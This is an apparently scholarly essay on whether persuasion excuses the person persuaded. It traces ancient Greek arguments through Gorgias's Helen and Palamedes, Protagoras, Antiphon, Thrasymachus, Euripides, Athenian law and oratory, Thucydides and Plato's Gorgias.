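But Mann points out that Palamedes may well fail to produce even a true belief, and Wilburn's account does not remove this difficulty. According to §13 of the *Helen*, a speaker this skilful should be able to shape his judges' souls however he likes, whether or not he can give them knowledge. Odysseus, though, has been trying to persuade the same judges. Two opposed speeches cannot both compel one hearer, so when both sides speak, at least one speech must be resistible. Gorgias avoids this problem in the *Helen*, where he never imagines anyone urging Helen to stay.

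In the legend the Greeks put Palamedes to death, so his speech seems to have failed. García Peña argues that Gorgias meant Palamedes's defence to fail. In his reading, the speech reasons excellently and displays good character convincingly, but makes no attempt to stir the judges' emotions. He compares it with the defence of Socrates, who also refused to beg and was also condemned. On this view the *Palamedes* confirms the *Helen* by showing what happens to a speaker who relies on reason alone.

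The evidence for this attractive idea is thin. The legend had already fixed the verdict, so any speech Gorgias wrote for Palamedes would have come before a conviction. Other readers take the speech as a model of the defence that could have saved him, and nothing in the text rules this out. Palamedes also doesn't avoid emotion altogether. He declines to appeal to pity, but in §§35–36 he appeals to the judges' fear and shame, warning that if they kill an innocent ally, all Greece will know of it and they will never escape the disgrace. In the legend he also had a forged letter and a pile of gold against him, so his death is poor evidence about what words can do by themselves.

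### Who is to blame for the verdict

Palamedes's warning in §36 matters more for the compulsion claim than anything he says about truth. He tells the judges that if they condemn him unjustly, the blame will fall on them and not on his accuser, because the decision is theirs.

In the *Helen*, Gorgias says the reverse. If he is right there, and Odysseus talks the judges into killing an innocent man, only Odysseus has done wrong. But Palamedes has a motive for saying otherwise, because he wants to frighten the judges into being careful, and telling them that they could blame Odysseus afterwards would not help him. Gorgias may simply have given each client the principle that client needed, as we would expect from Engler's picture of him as a teacher of both sides.

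But Palamedes gives a good reason for holding the judges responsible. A wrongful execution cannot be undone, so it calls for more caution than other decisions (§34), and the judges can wait before deciding. If they later pleaded that Odysseus's words had forced them, Palamedes's friends could reply that the judges had time to think and did not use it. Gorgias never explains why Menelaus could not say the same to Helen.

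## Protagoras and Antiphon: the sophist as a doctor who uses words

Ancient writers credit three other sophists with claims like Gorgias's. Protagoras is supposed to have said that a sophist improves people with words as a doctor does with drugs. Antiphon offered to cure grief by talking, and Thrasymachus boasted that he could enrage a crowd and then charm it into calm. Gorgias compared speech with drugs to excuse the hearer, whereas the other three, as far as we know, were promoting the speaker's skill.

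### Bitter food

Protagoras came from Abdera, on the north coast of the Aegean, and is best known for the sentence "man is the measure of all things". In Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. H. N. Fowler, 1921), Socrates takes this to mean that things are, for each person, as they appear to that person. If a wind makes one man shiver but leaves his friend comfortable, it is cold only for the man who shivers.

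But if everybody is right about everything, it is hard to see why anyone should pay Protagoras for lessons. Socrates jokes that on this theory Protagoras is no wiser than a tadpole. Protagoras is dead by the time of the conversation, so Socrates makes up a reply for him (166a–168c).

The reply starts with a sick man whose food tastes bitter. The same food tastes pleasant to a healthy man, and neither is mistaken about how it tastes to him. A doctor therefore has no false opinion to correct. He gives the sick man drugs that change his condition so that the food tastes better. Protagoras says that a sophist does the same with words. Someone whose soul is in a bad condition has bad thoughts, and the sophist improves the soul so that it has good ones. Inexperienced people call the new thoughts true, but Protagoras calls them better than the old ones and "in no wise truer".

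Protagoras applies the same idea to whole cities. Whatever a city considers just is just for that city, as long as it thinks so. A good orator makes beneficial things seem just to the city instead of harmful ones, and a sophist who can train such orators has earned his high fee.

So Protagoras, unlike Gorgias, has a way to tell good persuasion from evil persuasion. Good persuasion leaves the hearer in a better condition. But his view also means that he can no longer object to a speech because it is false. If nobody ever believes anything false, nobody can deceive anyone, so Helen could not plead that Paris had deceived her, and we could ask only whether his words did her good.

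Protagoras also leaves the hearer more authority than Gorgias does. He says that Socrates must put up with being a measure whether he likes it or not, so even a sophist's patient remains the judge of what is true for him. Nothing in the defence suggests that words force anyone. Patients generally go to a doctor because they want to get well, and Protagoras's pupils came to him and paid.

The defence does not make clear who decides what counts as better. Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, observes that the defence's examples suggest different answers. A sick man can judge for himself whether his dinner has improved, but an orator apparently has to actually benefit his city, whatever the citizens think. A. T. Cole, whom Keeling discusses, concluded that the defence mixes two theories and that only the one about the sick man is Protagoras's own.

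If each hearer decides, the standard is weak, because persuasion can change what the hearer counts as good. According to Plato's *Protagoras*, a pupil who did not want to pay the normal fee could pay whatever he thought the lessons were worth, but by then Protagoras's teaching had influenced his judgment. Likewise, a Helen whom Paris had just persuaded would say that he had done her good, while the regretful Helen of the *Iliad* would say the opposite. To decide between them, we need some idea of her good that does not depend on her opinion at the time.

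### The doctor's prediction

Socrates first tries a quick refutation. Most people think Protagoras is wrong, and since he holds that all opinions are true, he has to accept that they are right. Protagoras could answer that his theory is false for the people who reject it and still true for him, and many scholars have found fault with Socrates's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Democritus, who came from the same city as Protagoras, also argued that the theory refutes itself.

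The objection that Plato raises later (177c–179b) is more serious, because it concerns benefit. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Benefit lies in the future. Cities pass laws because they expect them to do good later, and they often get this wrong.
2. Suppose a man expects to come down with a fever and his doctor expects that he won't. They cannot both be right, since it would be ridiculous for him to be feverish to himself and not to the doctor.
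3. The expert is the better judge in such cases. A farmer knows better than a lyre-player how sweet a wine will be, and a cook knows better than an untrained guest how much the guest will enjoy his dinner.
4. Protagoras claimed to know better than any layman which arguments would persuade each of us in court. Otherwise nobody would have paid him.
5. So some people are wiser than others about what is going to happen, and not every opinion is true.

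Step 2 needs more support than Plato gives it. Protagoras could insist that each prediction is true for the person who makes it, and Socrates's companion Theodorus simply calls this absurd. Keeling supplies the missing reason with an example. I predict that a certain wine will taste dry to me tomorrow, and an expert predicts that it will taste sweet to me. If my prediction guarantees that I will find the wine dry, she can do nothing to improve the taste for me, and she is no expert. If she persuades me and I find it sweet, my prediction was false. Protagoras therefore has to give up either the claim that there are experts or the claim that nobody believes anything false.

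Protagoras might reply that people change so constantly that the man who made a prediction on Monday no longer exists when it fails on Tuesday, but then no doctor could cure anyone, because the man who takes the drug would never be the man who recovers. It also doesn't help to say that each person decides what is good for him, because even if the guest is the sole judge of whether he enjoyed his dinner, the cook may still have predicted this better than he did.

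I think Plato's objection succeeds, but only against someone who believes both that every opinion is true and that some people are experts. It applies to Protagoras because he charged for his expertise, but someone who did not believe in experts could still say that every opinion is true. Socrates also admits that it is harder to show that people are ever wrong about what they are feeling now, so the sick man's food may still be bitter for him.

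The comparison with medicine still holds too. A sophist can treat people with words, provided he admits to knowing something about their future that they don't. He must be right about what will help them, but what he tells them can be false. In a fragment of a Greek play by either Critias or Euripides, for example, a character says that some clever man invented the gods to frighten people who committed crimes in secret, "hiding the truth with a false tale". On this account, the inventor knew what people needed, and his story helped them by ending their lawlessness, even though it left them knowing less about the world than before.

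Plato's courtroom example raises a further problem for Protagoras. Knowing what will persuade jurors is different from knowing what is good for them, just as a cook may know you will love the sauce without knowing it will make you ill. Protagoras's high fees are evidence that his pupils thought he could persuade people, but not that he could improve anyone.

A speaker can predict what will convince a juror without forcing him to be convinced, just as a cook can correctly predict that a guest will ask for a second helping without making him eat it against his will. A defender of Gorgias might find the courtroom example encouraging because the juror may seem to have little control over the result if the speaker knows better than he does what will convince him.

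### Antiphon's room in Corinth

The story about Antiphon comes from the *Lives of the Ten Orators* (in Fowler's 1936 translation), a collection that survives among Plutarch's works but is probably not by him. It says that Antiphon invented a method of curing distress, like the treatments doctors have for the sick. He set up a room near the marketplace in Corinth and wrote on the door that he could cure people in distress with words. He asked visitors questions, found out what was causing their trouble and consoled them. Later he decided that the work was beneath him and turned to oratory.

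*Antiphon in the New Millennium* (Takhtajan 2022) collects the other versions. According to an anonymous biography, Antiphon charged for the treatment. Philostratus, a later writer on the sophists, says that Antiphon announced lectures and claimed he could rid the mind of any grief anyone could name, however terrible. Philostratus's word for these lectures, *nepentheis* ("grief-removing"), recalls Helen's drugged wine in the *Odyssey*. Rudolf Kassel thought the allusion was intentional.

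Gorgias also says that speech can take away pain, but Antiphon's treatment in Corinth needed the patient's cooperation. His visitors read the notice, came in and explained what was wrong, and he could not begin until they had answered his questions, whereas Helen's guests did not know what they were drinking. If persuasion works like Antiphon's treatment, the hearer takes part in it, and it would be odd for him to say afterwards that the words had overpowered him. Philostratus's lectures are closer to Gorgias, since the audience only has to listen.

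Scholars disagree about whether any of this happened. Gerard Pendrick, who edited the fragments of Antiphon the sophist, suspects that a comic poet or some later writer invented the story. John Morrison compared it to the Thinking-Shop that Aristophanes invented for Socrates in the *Clouds*, though he allowed that it might contain a little truth. William Furley looked for support in Antiphon's fragments and found a rich vocabulary for states of mind and advice for people in difficult situations. He concluded that such a practice was possible but that the fragments cannot prove it existed.

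Takhtajan sees "absolutely no reason" to doubt the story, partly because it fits so well with what Gorgias says about words and pain. This is too confident, because we would expect the same resemblance if a comic poet or biographer had read the *Helen* and imagined a sophist who started a business based on it.

The passage around the story is not very trustworthy either. Just before it, the biographer says that Antiphon wrote tragedies with Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, and he dates the grief cure to when Antiphon was still writing poetry. But he also says that the Athenians executed Antiphon after the oligarchy of 411 BC fell, and Dionysius did not come to power until about six years later. The biographer has evidently combined at least two men. In *Notes on pseudo-Plutarch's Life of Antiphon*, Edwards (1998) defends the biography as a useful source but still regards the grief cure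 as an anecdote.

Antiphon was a common name. Besides the tragic poet, it belonged to an orator from Rhamnus, near Athens, who wrote courtroom speeches for clients and was the man executed after 411. An Antiphon also wrote two treatises, *On Truth* and *On Concord*, and he may or may not have been the orator. Much of the dispute concerns Xenophon, who describes arguments between Socrates and "Antiphon the sophist". Pendrick thinks the label distinguishes this man from the orator. Gagarin (1990), in *The Ancient Tradition on the Identity of Antiphon*, replies that Greeks used "sophist" loosely, even of Socrates and the speechwriter Lysias. Takhtajan thinks Xenophon meant it as an insult, because in the same chapter Socrates compares people who sell wisdom to prostitutes.

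Most scholars now believe that the orator and the author of the treatises were the same person. If so, and if the story is true, the man who offered to console the grieving also wrote speeches to sway juries. Scholars who think they were two people usually say that the author of the treatises was the one with the room in Corinth.

### Thrasymachus and the crowd

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (267c–d, in Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates lists the tricks of famous teachers of speaking and ranks Thrasymachus of Chalcedon, a city on the Bosporus, first for tearful speeches about old age and poverty. He adds that Thrasymachus was a genius, "as he said", at rousing a crowd to anger and soothing it again with charms, and that nobody was better at spreading slanders or getting rid of them. The words "as he said" suggest that Plato is repeating Thrasymachus's own boast.

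Thrasymachus can make the crowd angry or calm, and presumably his client decides which, but he does not claim to do the crowd any good. Socrates responds with a story about a man who calls himself a doctor because he can warm people up, cool them down or make them vomit. A real doctor would ask whether he also knew which people needed these treatments, when, and how much. If the man said no, the doctor would think him mad.

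Even if the boast was true, it does not show that any particular hearer was helpless. A speaker can enrage a crowd of several hundred and count the speech a success even if a few dozen people remain unmoved. Gorgias needs a stronger claim to defend Helen, because she was the only hearer.

### How far there was a sophistic view

Gorgias is the only one of these four men whose comparison we can read in his own words. Thrasymachus's boast and Protagoras's defence both come from Plato, who was a child when Protagoras died in about 420 BC, and the story about Antiphon comes from biographers who lived centuries later. The best-known sentences that survive from Protagoras himself are about man as the measure of all things, the difficulty of knowing anything about the gods, and the two opposing arguments on every subject, and none of them mentions medicine.

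Plato is open about having composed the defence himself. Socrates apologises that it is a small effort compared with what Protagoras would have managed, and later worries that he has no authority to make concessions for a dead man. Many scholars doubt that it represents Protagoras at all, because its account of wisdom seems to conflict with the claim that everyone is a measure. Keeling stays neutral and points out that Protagoras may not have noticed the conflict. That is reasonable, since people often hold inconsistent views.

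Keeling's suggestion that the comparison between words and drugs has a background in Gorgias raises a more damaging doubt. If Plato took the comparison from the *Helen* and gave it to Protagoras, the resemblance is not evidence that the two sophists thought alike.

The encyclopedia article *Sophists, The* notes that in Plato's dialogues Protagoras teaches virtue, while Gorgias and Thrasymachus teach only rhetoric. This would explain why Protagoras needs a standard of benefit and the other two do not, since someone who sells self-improvement has to say what improvement is. But the division comes from Plato, who may have made it neater than it was.

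Several sophists probably advertised the power of words over people's feelings and opinions, some of them in the language of medicine or magic. There is no good evidence that they shared Gorgias's claim that persuasion compels. Protagoras, Antiphon and Thrasymachus all had reasons to say that words were powerful, but none of them concludes in any surviving report that a persuaded person is free of blame.

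One of the sample court speeches that survive under Antiphon's name argues in the opposite direction. A young man has accidentally killed someone with a javelin, and the defence clears him by blaming the victim, who stepped into its path. Binghamton University's *Sophist Readings* explains that, on this argument, the victim both caused his own death and punished the killer, who was himself. In the *Helen*, Gorgias never considers whether Helen might have helped to bring about what happened to her.

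## Whom Athenians blamed: Helen on stage, seduced wives and misled voters

Gorgias lets nobody speak against Helen, but in 415 BC an Athenian audience watched her mother-in-law, Hecuba, do so in Euripides's *The Trojan Women* (trans. Edward P. Coleridge, 1906). Troy has fallen, and Menelaus has come to kill his wife. He says he is not there to argue, but Hecuba, the queen of Troy and mother of Paris, asks him to hear Helen out and then hear her own reply (lines 914–1032).

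Helen first blames Hecuba for giving birth to Paris, and Priam for letting the child live although a dream had warned of what he would do. Then Aphrodite promised Helen to Paris as a bribe. Helen says this benefited Greece, because the rival goddesses had offered him power over the Greeks, but she alone suffered for it. When Paris came to Sparta, Aphrodite came with him, and Menelaus left him in the house and sailed to Crete. Helen thinks she deserves a pardon, because even Zeus is Aphrodite's slave. After Paris died, she says, she tried to climb down from the walls on ropes, but another Trojan, Deiphobus, made her his wife by force.

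Helen pleads two of Gorgias's four causes, the gods and force, but she never says that Paris talked her into leaving. Nobody knows whether the play or the speech came first, so Gorgias may have added a plea that Euripides had not thought of, or Euripides may have passed over one that Gorgias had already made. Leaving it out made good dramatic sense, because Helen is talking to her husband, and saying that Paris had persuaded her would mean admitting that she had agreed to go. The chorus worries about Helen's own powers of persuasion, and its leader begs Hecuba to demolish Helen's arguments because Helen pleads so well for someone so wicked.

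Hecuba mocks the idea that Aphrodite travelled to Sparta, since the goddess could have stayed in heaven and moved Helen and her whole town to Troy. She explains instead that Paris was very handsome, and tells Helen that "when you saw him your mind straight became your Aphrodite". She adds that he arrived in foreign clothes bright with gold, and that Helen looked forward to spending the wealth of Troy.

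This is nearly Gorgias's account of how the sight of Paris filled Helen with desire (§19). Hecuba and Gorgias could agree about everything that happened inside Helen and still disagree about whether to blame her, because Gorgias thinks the desire came from outside and overcame her, while Hecuba thinks it was Helen's own desire, which she calls by a goddess's name.

Euripides also has Hecuba describe Helen's conduct. She says that no Spartan saw Paris use force and that Helen did not cry for help, although her brothers were still alive. In Troy, according to Hecuba, Helen praised Menelaus when the Greeks were winning and forgot him when they were losing. Hecuba says she often advised Helen to leave and offered to smuggle her to the Greek ships, but Helen refused. If this is true, Helen heard persuasion from both sides and followed her own advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the claim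 that speech or love had overpowered her soul. Hecuba is bitter because her city is in ruins, but the only witnesses Helen cites are guards who never appear on stage.

Menelaus decides that Helen left "without constraint" and that her talk of Aphrodite is "mere bluster", and he threatens her with stoning. But the audience knew from the *Odyssey* that she would end up back in Sparta as his wife, so losing the argument did her little harm.

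### Seducers and wives

If an Athenian wife said her lover had persuaded her, this would have counted against him without helping her. Lysias wrote *On the Murder of Eratosthenes* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1930) for Euphiletus, who was on trial for murder after catching his wife with Eratosthenes and killing him. The defence includes an argument about persuasion and force (§§30–33).

1. A man who catches an adulterer in the act with his wife, or even with his mistress, may kill him.
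2. A man who forces himself on a free person has only to pay double damages.
3. So the lawgiver thought that people who use persuasion deserve a heavier penalty than people who use force.

Euphiletus explains why the lawgiver might have thought so. A woman hates a man who forces her, he says, but a man who persuades her corrupts her soul, so that she becomes more attached to him than to her husband. The persuader gets control of the household, and nobody can be sure who fathered the children.

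Gorgias could have quoted the remark about the soul with approval, but his defence of Helen treats persuasion as equivalent to force, and Euphiletus's argument depends on a difference between them. For Euphiletus, the persuader is more dangerous to a husband because persuasion changes the wife's own wishes, which force does not. Nothing in this argument makes her innocent. Euphiletus also concedes that he would have been wrong to lure Eratosthenes to the house if only words had passed between the lovers (§§37–38), so even on his account persuasion made the crime worse but was not a crime by itself.

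Many historians accepted Euphiletus's account of the penalties, but Harris (1990) argued in *Did the Athenians Regard Seduction as a Worse Crime than Rape?* that Euphiletus misrepresents them. Greek had no exact word for rape, as Harris points out in *Did Rape Exist in Classical Athens?*, but a prosecutor could charge a rapist with *hybris*, an outrage against someone's honour. The court set the penalty, which could be death. Harris also favours reading the rule on lawful killing as covering rapists, and cites the myth in which the god Ares stood trial for killing one. If Harris is right, Athenians could punish both seduction and rape with death, and step 3 does not follow.

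Plutarch's *Life of Solon* seems to support Euphiletus only in part. Plutarch says that Solon let people kill an adulterer they caught in the act but fined a rapist only 100 drachmas, and he calls such laws absurd. Harris suspects that Plutarch took this view from Euphiletus's speech. But Plutarch also gives the fine for a man who used persuasion as 20 drachmas, a fifth of the fine for force.

Harris thinks the argument served only to make what Eratosthenes had done look worse, since Euphiletus's case rested on the rule about lawful killing. *Athenian Attitudes to Rape and Seduction* (1991) quotes with approval his conclusion that the argument is "not a reflection of widely held social attitudes". Harris is probably right about the penalties. But Lysias was a professional speechwriter and is unlikely to have given his client an argument he expected the jurors to laugh at. The speech is therefore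 decent evidence that an Athenian jury could believe that seducers corrupt women's souls, though it is poor evidence that any lawgiver had this in mind.

The wife's own penalty appears in *Theomnestus and Apollodorus Against Neaera* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1939), a prosecution speech that survives among the works of Demosthenes. Apollodorus, who delivers this part, has the clerk read out the law on adultery (§§86–87). A husband who catches an adulterer with his wife must stop living with her or lose his civic rights. She may not attend public sacrifices, although foreign women and slaves may. If she goes anyway, anyone may do anything to her short of killing her.

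The law as Apollodorus quotes it makes no exception for a woman whose lover was unusually persuasive. He says its purpose is to frighten women into living soberly, and such a threat makes sense only if a woman can listen to a seducer and refuse him. If the compulsion claim were true, the law would be threatening women with punishment for something they could not prevent.

However, Apollodorus says the ban on attending sacrifices was also meant to protect the sanctuaries from pollution. Greeks thought pollution could affect people who had done nothing wrong, so the ban is not conclusive evidence of blame. A husband who was unsure of his heirs also had a reason to divorce his wife, however she had come to be unfaithful. Apollodorus himself does blame such a woman, and calls what she has done a sin.

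### Persuaded men

Athenian men who had given in to persuasion sometimes fared better than seduced wives. Solon's law on wills, which speakers were still citing in the fourth century, is closer to Gorgias's argument than anything in the law of adultery. As Plutarch reports it, a man without children could leave his property to anyone he liked, unless he made the will under the influence of sickness or drugs, in prison, under compulsion, or because his wife had persuaded him. Plutarch approves of grouping these together. He thinks persuading someone to do wrong is no better than forcing him to, since both can pervert his reason.

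Plutarch's explanation closely resembles §12 of the *Helen*, and the law's list even includes drugs. But Plutarch lived more than six centuries after Solon, and the explanation may be his own. The law also only cancelled the will, so nobody had to decide whether the dead man deserved blame for listening to his wife. And the only persuasion on the list is a wife's. If speech itself compelled people, hardly any will would have been valid, yet a will apparently still stood when a nephew had talked his uncle into leaving him a farm.

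In Hypereides's *Against Athenogenes*, a court speech from later in the fourth century, a man tries to extend this rule to a contract that will ruin him. He made it after Antigone, a courtesan working with the seller, won his trust and took 300 drachmas from him on a pretext. He says love upsets a man's natural balance "when it takes a woman as its ally", and argues that if a wife's influence can cancel a will, a courtesan's influence should cancel his contract. He also accuses the pair of setting a trap, so his excuse does not rest on persuasion alone.

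Under Athenian law, a man could ask a court to undo what a woman had persuaded him to do, but a woman who gave in to a man lost her home. Gorgias's defence of Helen looks unusually generous by comparison, even if it diminishes her agency. He excuses a runaway wife because she was persuaded, an excuse the law recognised for husbands.

Being deceived about a plain fact was a better excuse than being persuaded. *Against Neaera* includes the story of Theogenes, a magistrate whose wife, Phano, performed secret rites for the city. The Areopagus, an old and respected council, learned that Phano was Neaera's daughter, which made her unfit for the role, and was inclined to fine Theogenes. He pleaded that his friend Stephanus had passed Phano off as his own legitimate daughter, and that he was inexperienced and trusting. He offered to prove his good faith by sending her away. According to Apollodorus,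 the council believed Theogenes and forgave him because he had been deceived. He went straight home, threw Phano out and dismissed Stephanus from his staff (§§81–83).

This is the narrower excuse that §8 of the *Helen* would support, where the persuader also deceives. But Theogenes had to earn it from the council by explaining why he had believed Stephanus and by acting as soon as he learned the truth. Hecuba complains that Helen took no such step, even with a ship waiting for her.

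### Voters and their advisers

In politics, the people who had been persuaded also judged who was to blame. In 427 BC, the year of Gorgias's embassy, the Assembly voted to kill every man in Mytilene, a city that had revolted from Athens, and to enslave the women and children. The next day most citizens wanted a chance to reconsider, and the Assembly met again. Thucydides gives two of the speeches in *The Mitylenian Debate* (an extract from his history, trans. Richard Crawley), in his own words but supposedly close to what the speakers said.

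Cleon, who had carried the original motion, tells the citizens that they are to blame if clever speakers mislead them (3.38). He says they go to hear a speech as they would a sight, and trust a critic's version of events over what they saw themselves. They applaud a point almost before the speaker has made it but are slow to see where it leads. He calls them "very slaves to the pleasure of the ear", more like a rhetorician's audience than a city's council.

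Cleon and Gorgias describe similar effects, but Cleon blames the citizens for their own slavery, because they come for the pleasure and could listen differently. He accepts force as an excuse, but does not list persuasion as one. He would make allowances for a city that an enemy forced to revolt, and he says that mercy is only for "unwilling offenders". In his view, the common people of Mytilene deserve the same punishment as the aristocrats, because they joined the aristocrats' revolt thinking it was safer. Cleon was also trying to sway a crowd, and he used a clever speech of his own to attack clever speeches.

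Diodotus, who answered him, complains that when a decision turns out badly, citizens punish the one man who recommended it and never themselves, "his numerous companions in error" (3.43). If those who gave advice and those who took it suffered equally, he says, the citizens would judge more calmly.

Athenian practice, as Diodotus describes it, matches Gorgias here, since the Athenians punish the persuader but not the people he persuaded. Diodotus objects that people who never have to answer for a vote have less reason to think hard before casting it. This holds even if a speaker does sometimes overpower a crowd, so the objection doesn't require any theory of how speech acts on the soul. Punishing thousands of voters for a mistake would hardly be practical, and Diodotus does not propose it. He asks the Athenians to stop punishing advisers who were merely unlucky.

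Later in the speech Diodotus sounds more like Gorgias. He says that hope and greed lead people into ruin and, though invisible, are far stronger than the dangers people can see (3.45). Gorgias says something similar about speech and its invisible body in §8. But Diodotus infers only that the death penalty will not deter rebels. He is willing to suppose that the Mytilenians are guilty, and asks what would be useful to Athens.

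Diodotus narrowly won the vote. A second ship reached Mytilene just after the Athenian commander had read the order to kill everyone, in time to stop him. Thucydides says Cleon had by far the most influence over the common people, yet about half the voters opposed him. Diodotus had also argued against the killings at the first meeting, and lost. Many citizens then changed their minds overnight, apparently because they had thought about what they had done.

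Diodotus's complaint also fits how Athenians reacted in 413 BC to the news that their expedition to Sicily had ended in total defeat. In Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Crawley's translation, 1914), they turn on the speakers who had promoted it, "just as if they had not themselves voted it" (8.1). They are also furious with the soothsayers who had encouraged them to hope for victory. Thucydides plainly thinks the voters shared the blame. The voters might have answered that the speakers had misinformed them about a distant island, but their anger at the soothsayers suggests that they had been eager for good news.

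In 406 BC the Athenians went as far as bringing charges. Their fleet had won a battle near the Arginusae islands, but shipwrecked sailors drowned because nobody picked them up, and the Assembly considered whether to execute the generals. In Xenophon's *Hellenica* (trans. Carleton L. Brownson), Euryptolemus argues that a storm had made the rescue impossible. He asks that each general get a separate trial and time to defend himself, and says that if the citizens follow this advice, neither he nor anyone else will be able to deceive them. They voted for his proposal at first, but after an objection they voted again, judged all the generals together and condemned eight. The city executed the six who were in Athens.

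Not long afterwards the Athenians regretted this and voted for complaints against anyone who had "deceived the people" (1.7.35). Five men faced complaints, including a politician called Callixeinus. All five escaped before trial, during an outbreak of civil strife. Callixeinus eventually came back, but everybody hated him, and he starved to death.

Xenophon does not mention anyone suggesting that the voters had also done wrong. Gorgias likewise blames the persuader and not the persuaded in §12, but his reason is that the persuaded person was compelled, whereas the voters' excuse was that they had been deceived. That excuse was weak, because Euryptolemus had offered them a way to protect themselves against deception and they had turned it down. They were also judging their own case.

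Athenians had a principled reason, besides their own convenience, to blame misleading speakers rather than the people they misled. At every meeting of the Council, the Assembly or a court, a herald cursed anyone who misled his listeners with a speech, but not the listeners themselves. In 352 BC a prosecutor explained to a jury why this was fair. He said that jurors swear to vote by their honest judgement and that speeches guide that judgement, so a juror who has been misled still keeps his oath. He did not excuse jurors who vote out of spite or favour. His argument depends on the juror's honesty and does not require that the speech was irresistible.

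The Athenians also tried to protect themselves from being misled by speeches. According to Apollodorus, when the Assembly voted to make a foreigner a citizen, the grant took effect only if more than 6,000 Athenians confirmed it by secret ballot at the next meeting (§§89–91). Even then, any citizen could challenge it in court. He says that courts had taken citizenship away from people whose supporters had deceived the Assembly, including Peitholas of Thessaly and Apollonides of Olynthus. A second vote would be little use if a speaker could shape souls however he wanted, since he could persuade the Assembly again, but it would be very useful if the effect of a speech often wears off, or if people judge better when they have time to think and can vote in secret.

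## Plato's and Aristotle's replies

The Athenians voted twice on important matters, which gave them time to think about what a speaker had told them. Plato agreed that time mattered. In his *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury that he could have convinced them if Athens spread capital trials over several days, as other cities did. In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by Nichols), Socrates says that no orator could teach a large crowd about justice in a short time (455a). But he also suggests that people who lack knowledge may be unable to tell an expert from a flatterer, a problem that extra time may not solve.

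Plato probably wrote the *Gorgias* in the 380s BC, when Gorgias was in his nineties or older. According to an ancient anecdote, Gorgias read it and said that he had never said or heard any of these things. Wilburn, in his chapter for Shaw's collection, treats the story as apocryphal and argues that the main ideas of Plato's character do appear in Gorgias's own works. He also notes that Gorgias describes the power of speech in the *Helen* in order to excuse the person it persuades, an excuse that is not central to Plato's dialogue. We have to infer Plato's view of this excuse from what Socrates says about knowledge, pleasure and wanting. Plato's pupil Aristotle discusses forced action directly.

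### The orator and the sick man

Socrates begins by asking Gorgias what his art is good for. A doctor would say that the greatest good is health, and a businessman would say wealth. Gorgias answers that persuasion gives a man freedom for himself and rule over others in his own city (452d). A man who can persuade juries, the Council and the Assembly will have the doctor as his slave, and the businessman will make money for him.

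This probably appealed to ambitious pupils. Nichols observes that Diodotus, in Thucydides's account of the debate on Mytilene, also calls freedom and rule over others the greatest things. Wilburn cites Xenophon's report that Proxenus studied with Gorgias because he wanted to become able to rule.

But the orator needs other people's votes to rule the doctor. A jury has to take away the doctor's property, and Gorgias does not say whether the jurors are slaves too. If speech compels them, as in the *Helen*, the doctor can blame only the orator; otherwise he can blame the jurors as well.

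As evidence of this power, Gorgias says he has often gone with his brother and other doctors to visit patients who refused to drink a drug or let the doctor cut or burn them (456b). He says he persuaded them when the doctor could not.

In the *Helen*, speech acts on the soul as a drug acts on the body. In this story, the drug has no effect until the patient agrees to drink it, and Gorgias has to persuade him because he is free to refuse. The doctor's assistants could have held the man down for surgery, but most patients would see a great difference between being held down and being talked into it. So the story supports the ordinary Greek contrast between persuasion and force.

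Gorgias's story about persuading patients is also an example of good persuasion, which the *Helen* lacks, but he does not tell us what he said to them. He may have explained that an untreated wound would kill them, or promised that the knife would not hurt. Either speech could have saved a patient's life, but only the explanation would have helped him decide for himself.

Gorgias then claims that an orator could beat a doctor in an election for public physician (456b–c). This is a much worse use of the same skill. If Gorgias's patients recovered, it was because a doctor had chosen the treatment, but a city that elected the orator would have no doctor to choose it.

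### Whether the hearer can tell

Socrates asks Gorgias whether learning something is the same as believing it (454c–455a). They agree that it is not, because there can be false beliefs but no false knowledge. Yet people who have learned something and people who merely believe it have all been persuaded, so one kind of persuasion must produce knowledge and another only belief. A teacher of arithmetic persuades his pupils about odd and even numbers by teaching them. Gorgias admits that an orator in court only makes the jurors believe things about justice.

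Socrates distinguishes hearers who end up with knowledge from those who end up with belief alone. This resembles the distinction between informing and overpowering, which Gorgias never drew in the *Helen*, but it does not concern how much choice the hearers had. If a neighbour tells me that the bridge is down and I believe him, I have belief without knowledge, but he has not overpowered me. A pupil who follows a proof has less choice about what to believe, and Gorgias himself says that a teacher "persuades most of all" (453d).

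The distinction between teaching and mere persuasion may not help a hearer decide whom to trust. Socrates points out that the orator is more persuasive than the doctor only among people who do not know about medicine (459a–c). The orator needs no medical knowledge, only some device for seeming to know more than the doctor. Teaching and persuasion therefore look alike to the people who most need to tell them apart. Socrates also says that many people seem healthy and only a doctor or a trainer would notice that they are not (464a). In the *Charmides* he argues that only another doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. If so, only hearers who already know the subject can use the distinction, and they no longer need it.

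Even hearers who don't know a subject can test indirectly whether a speaker knows it or has taught them anything. A boy who has learned to add can do a sum that his teacher never showed him, while a juror who was merely carried along may be unable to say why he voted as he did. A hearer can also ask the speaker to explain himself. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that someone who practices a real art can give a reasoned account of what he does (465a), and he makes Gorgias give short answers instead of long speeches. He also suggests that anyone applying to be public doctor should first show whom he has cured (514d). None of these tests is foolproof, since a quack may have fluent answers and grateful patients.

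Nichols points out that Socrates's own persuasion, like the orators', may produce belief without knowledge, since he often says that he knows nothing and does not teach. If so, he differs from the orators mainly in how he treats the person he is talking to. An orator who needs a jury's votes that day can hardly want to be refuted, but Socrates says he would rather be refuted than refute someone else, because being freed from a false opinion is a greater benefit than freeing another person from one (458a).

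### Blaming the boxing teacher

Gorgias argues that when a pupil misuses rhetoric, the pupil is to blame and not the teacher (456c–457c). If a man learns to box and then beats up his father, he says, the city should not hate or banish his trainer, who taught him to fight enemies and criminals. In the same way, if a man uses rhetoric to do wrong, the city should banish or execute him and leave his teacher alone.

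The comparison with the trainer is reasonable as far as it goes. We would blame the trainer only if he had known what the pupil was planning, or had been careless about whom he taught. The comparison is also consistent with §12 of the *Helen*, where the blame belongs to the man who persuades. But it has no separate place for the people he persuades. They presumably correspond to the father the pupil hits, who is only a victim, whereas an Athenian crowd had to vote before an orator could use it to harm anyone.

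The comparison with boxing helps Gorgias much less if speech compels its hearers. Boxers can fight fairly, against opponents who have agreed to fight. But if persuading someone is like kidnapping them, teaching rhetoric is like teaching kidnapping, and nobody would excuse a teacher of kidnapping because he meant his pupils to kidnap only bad people.

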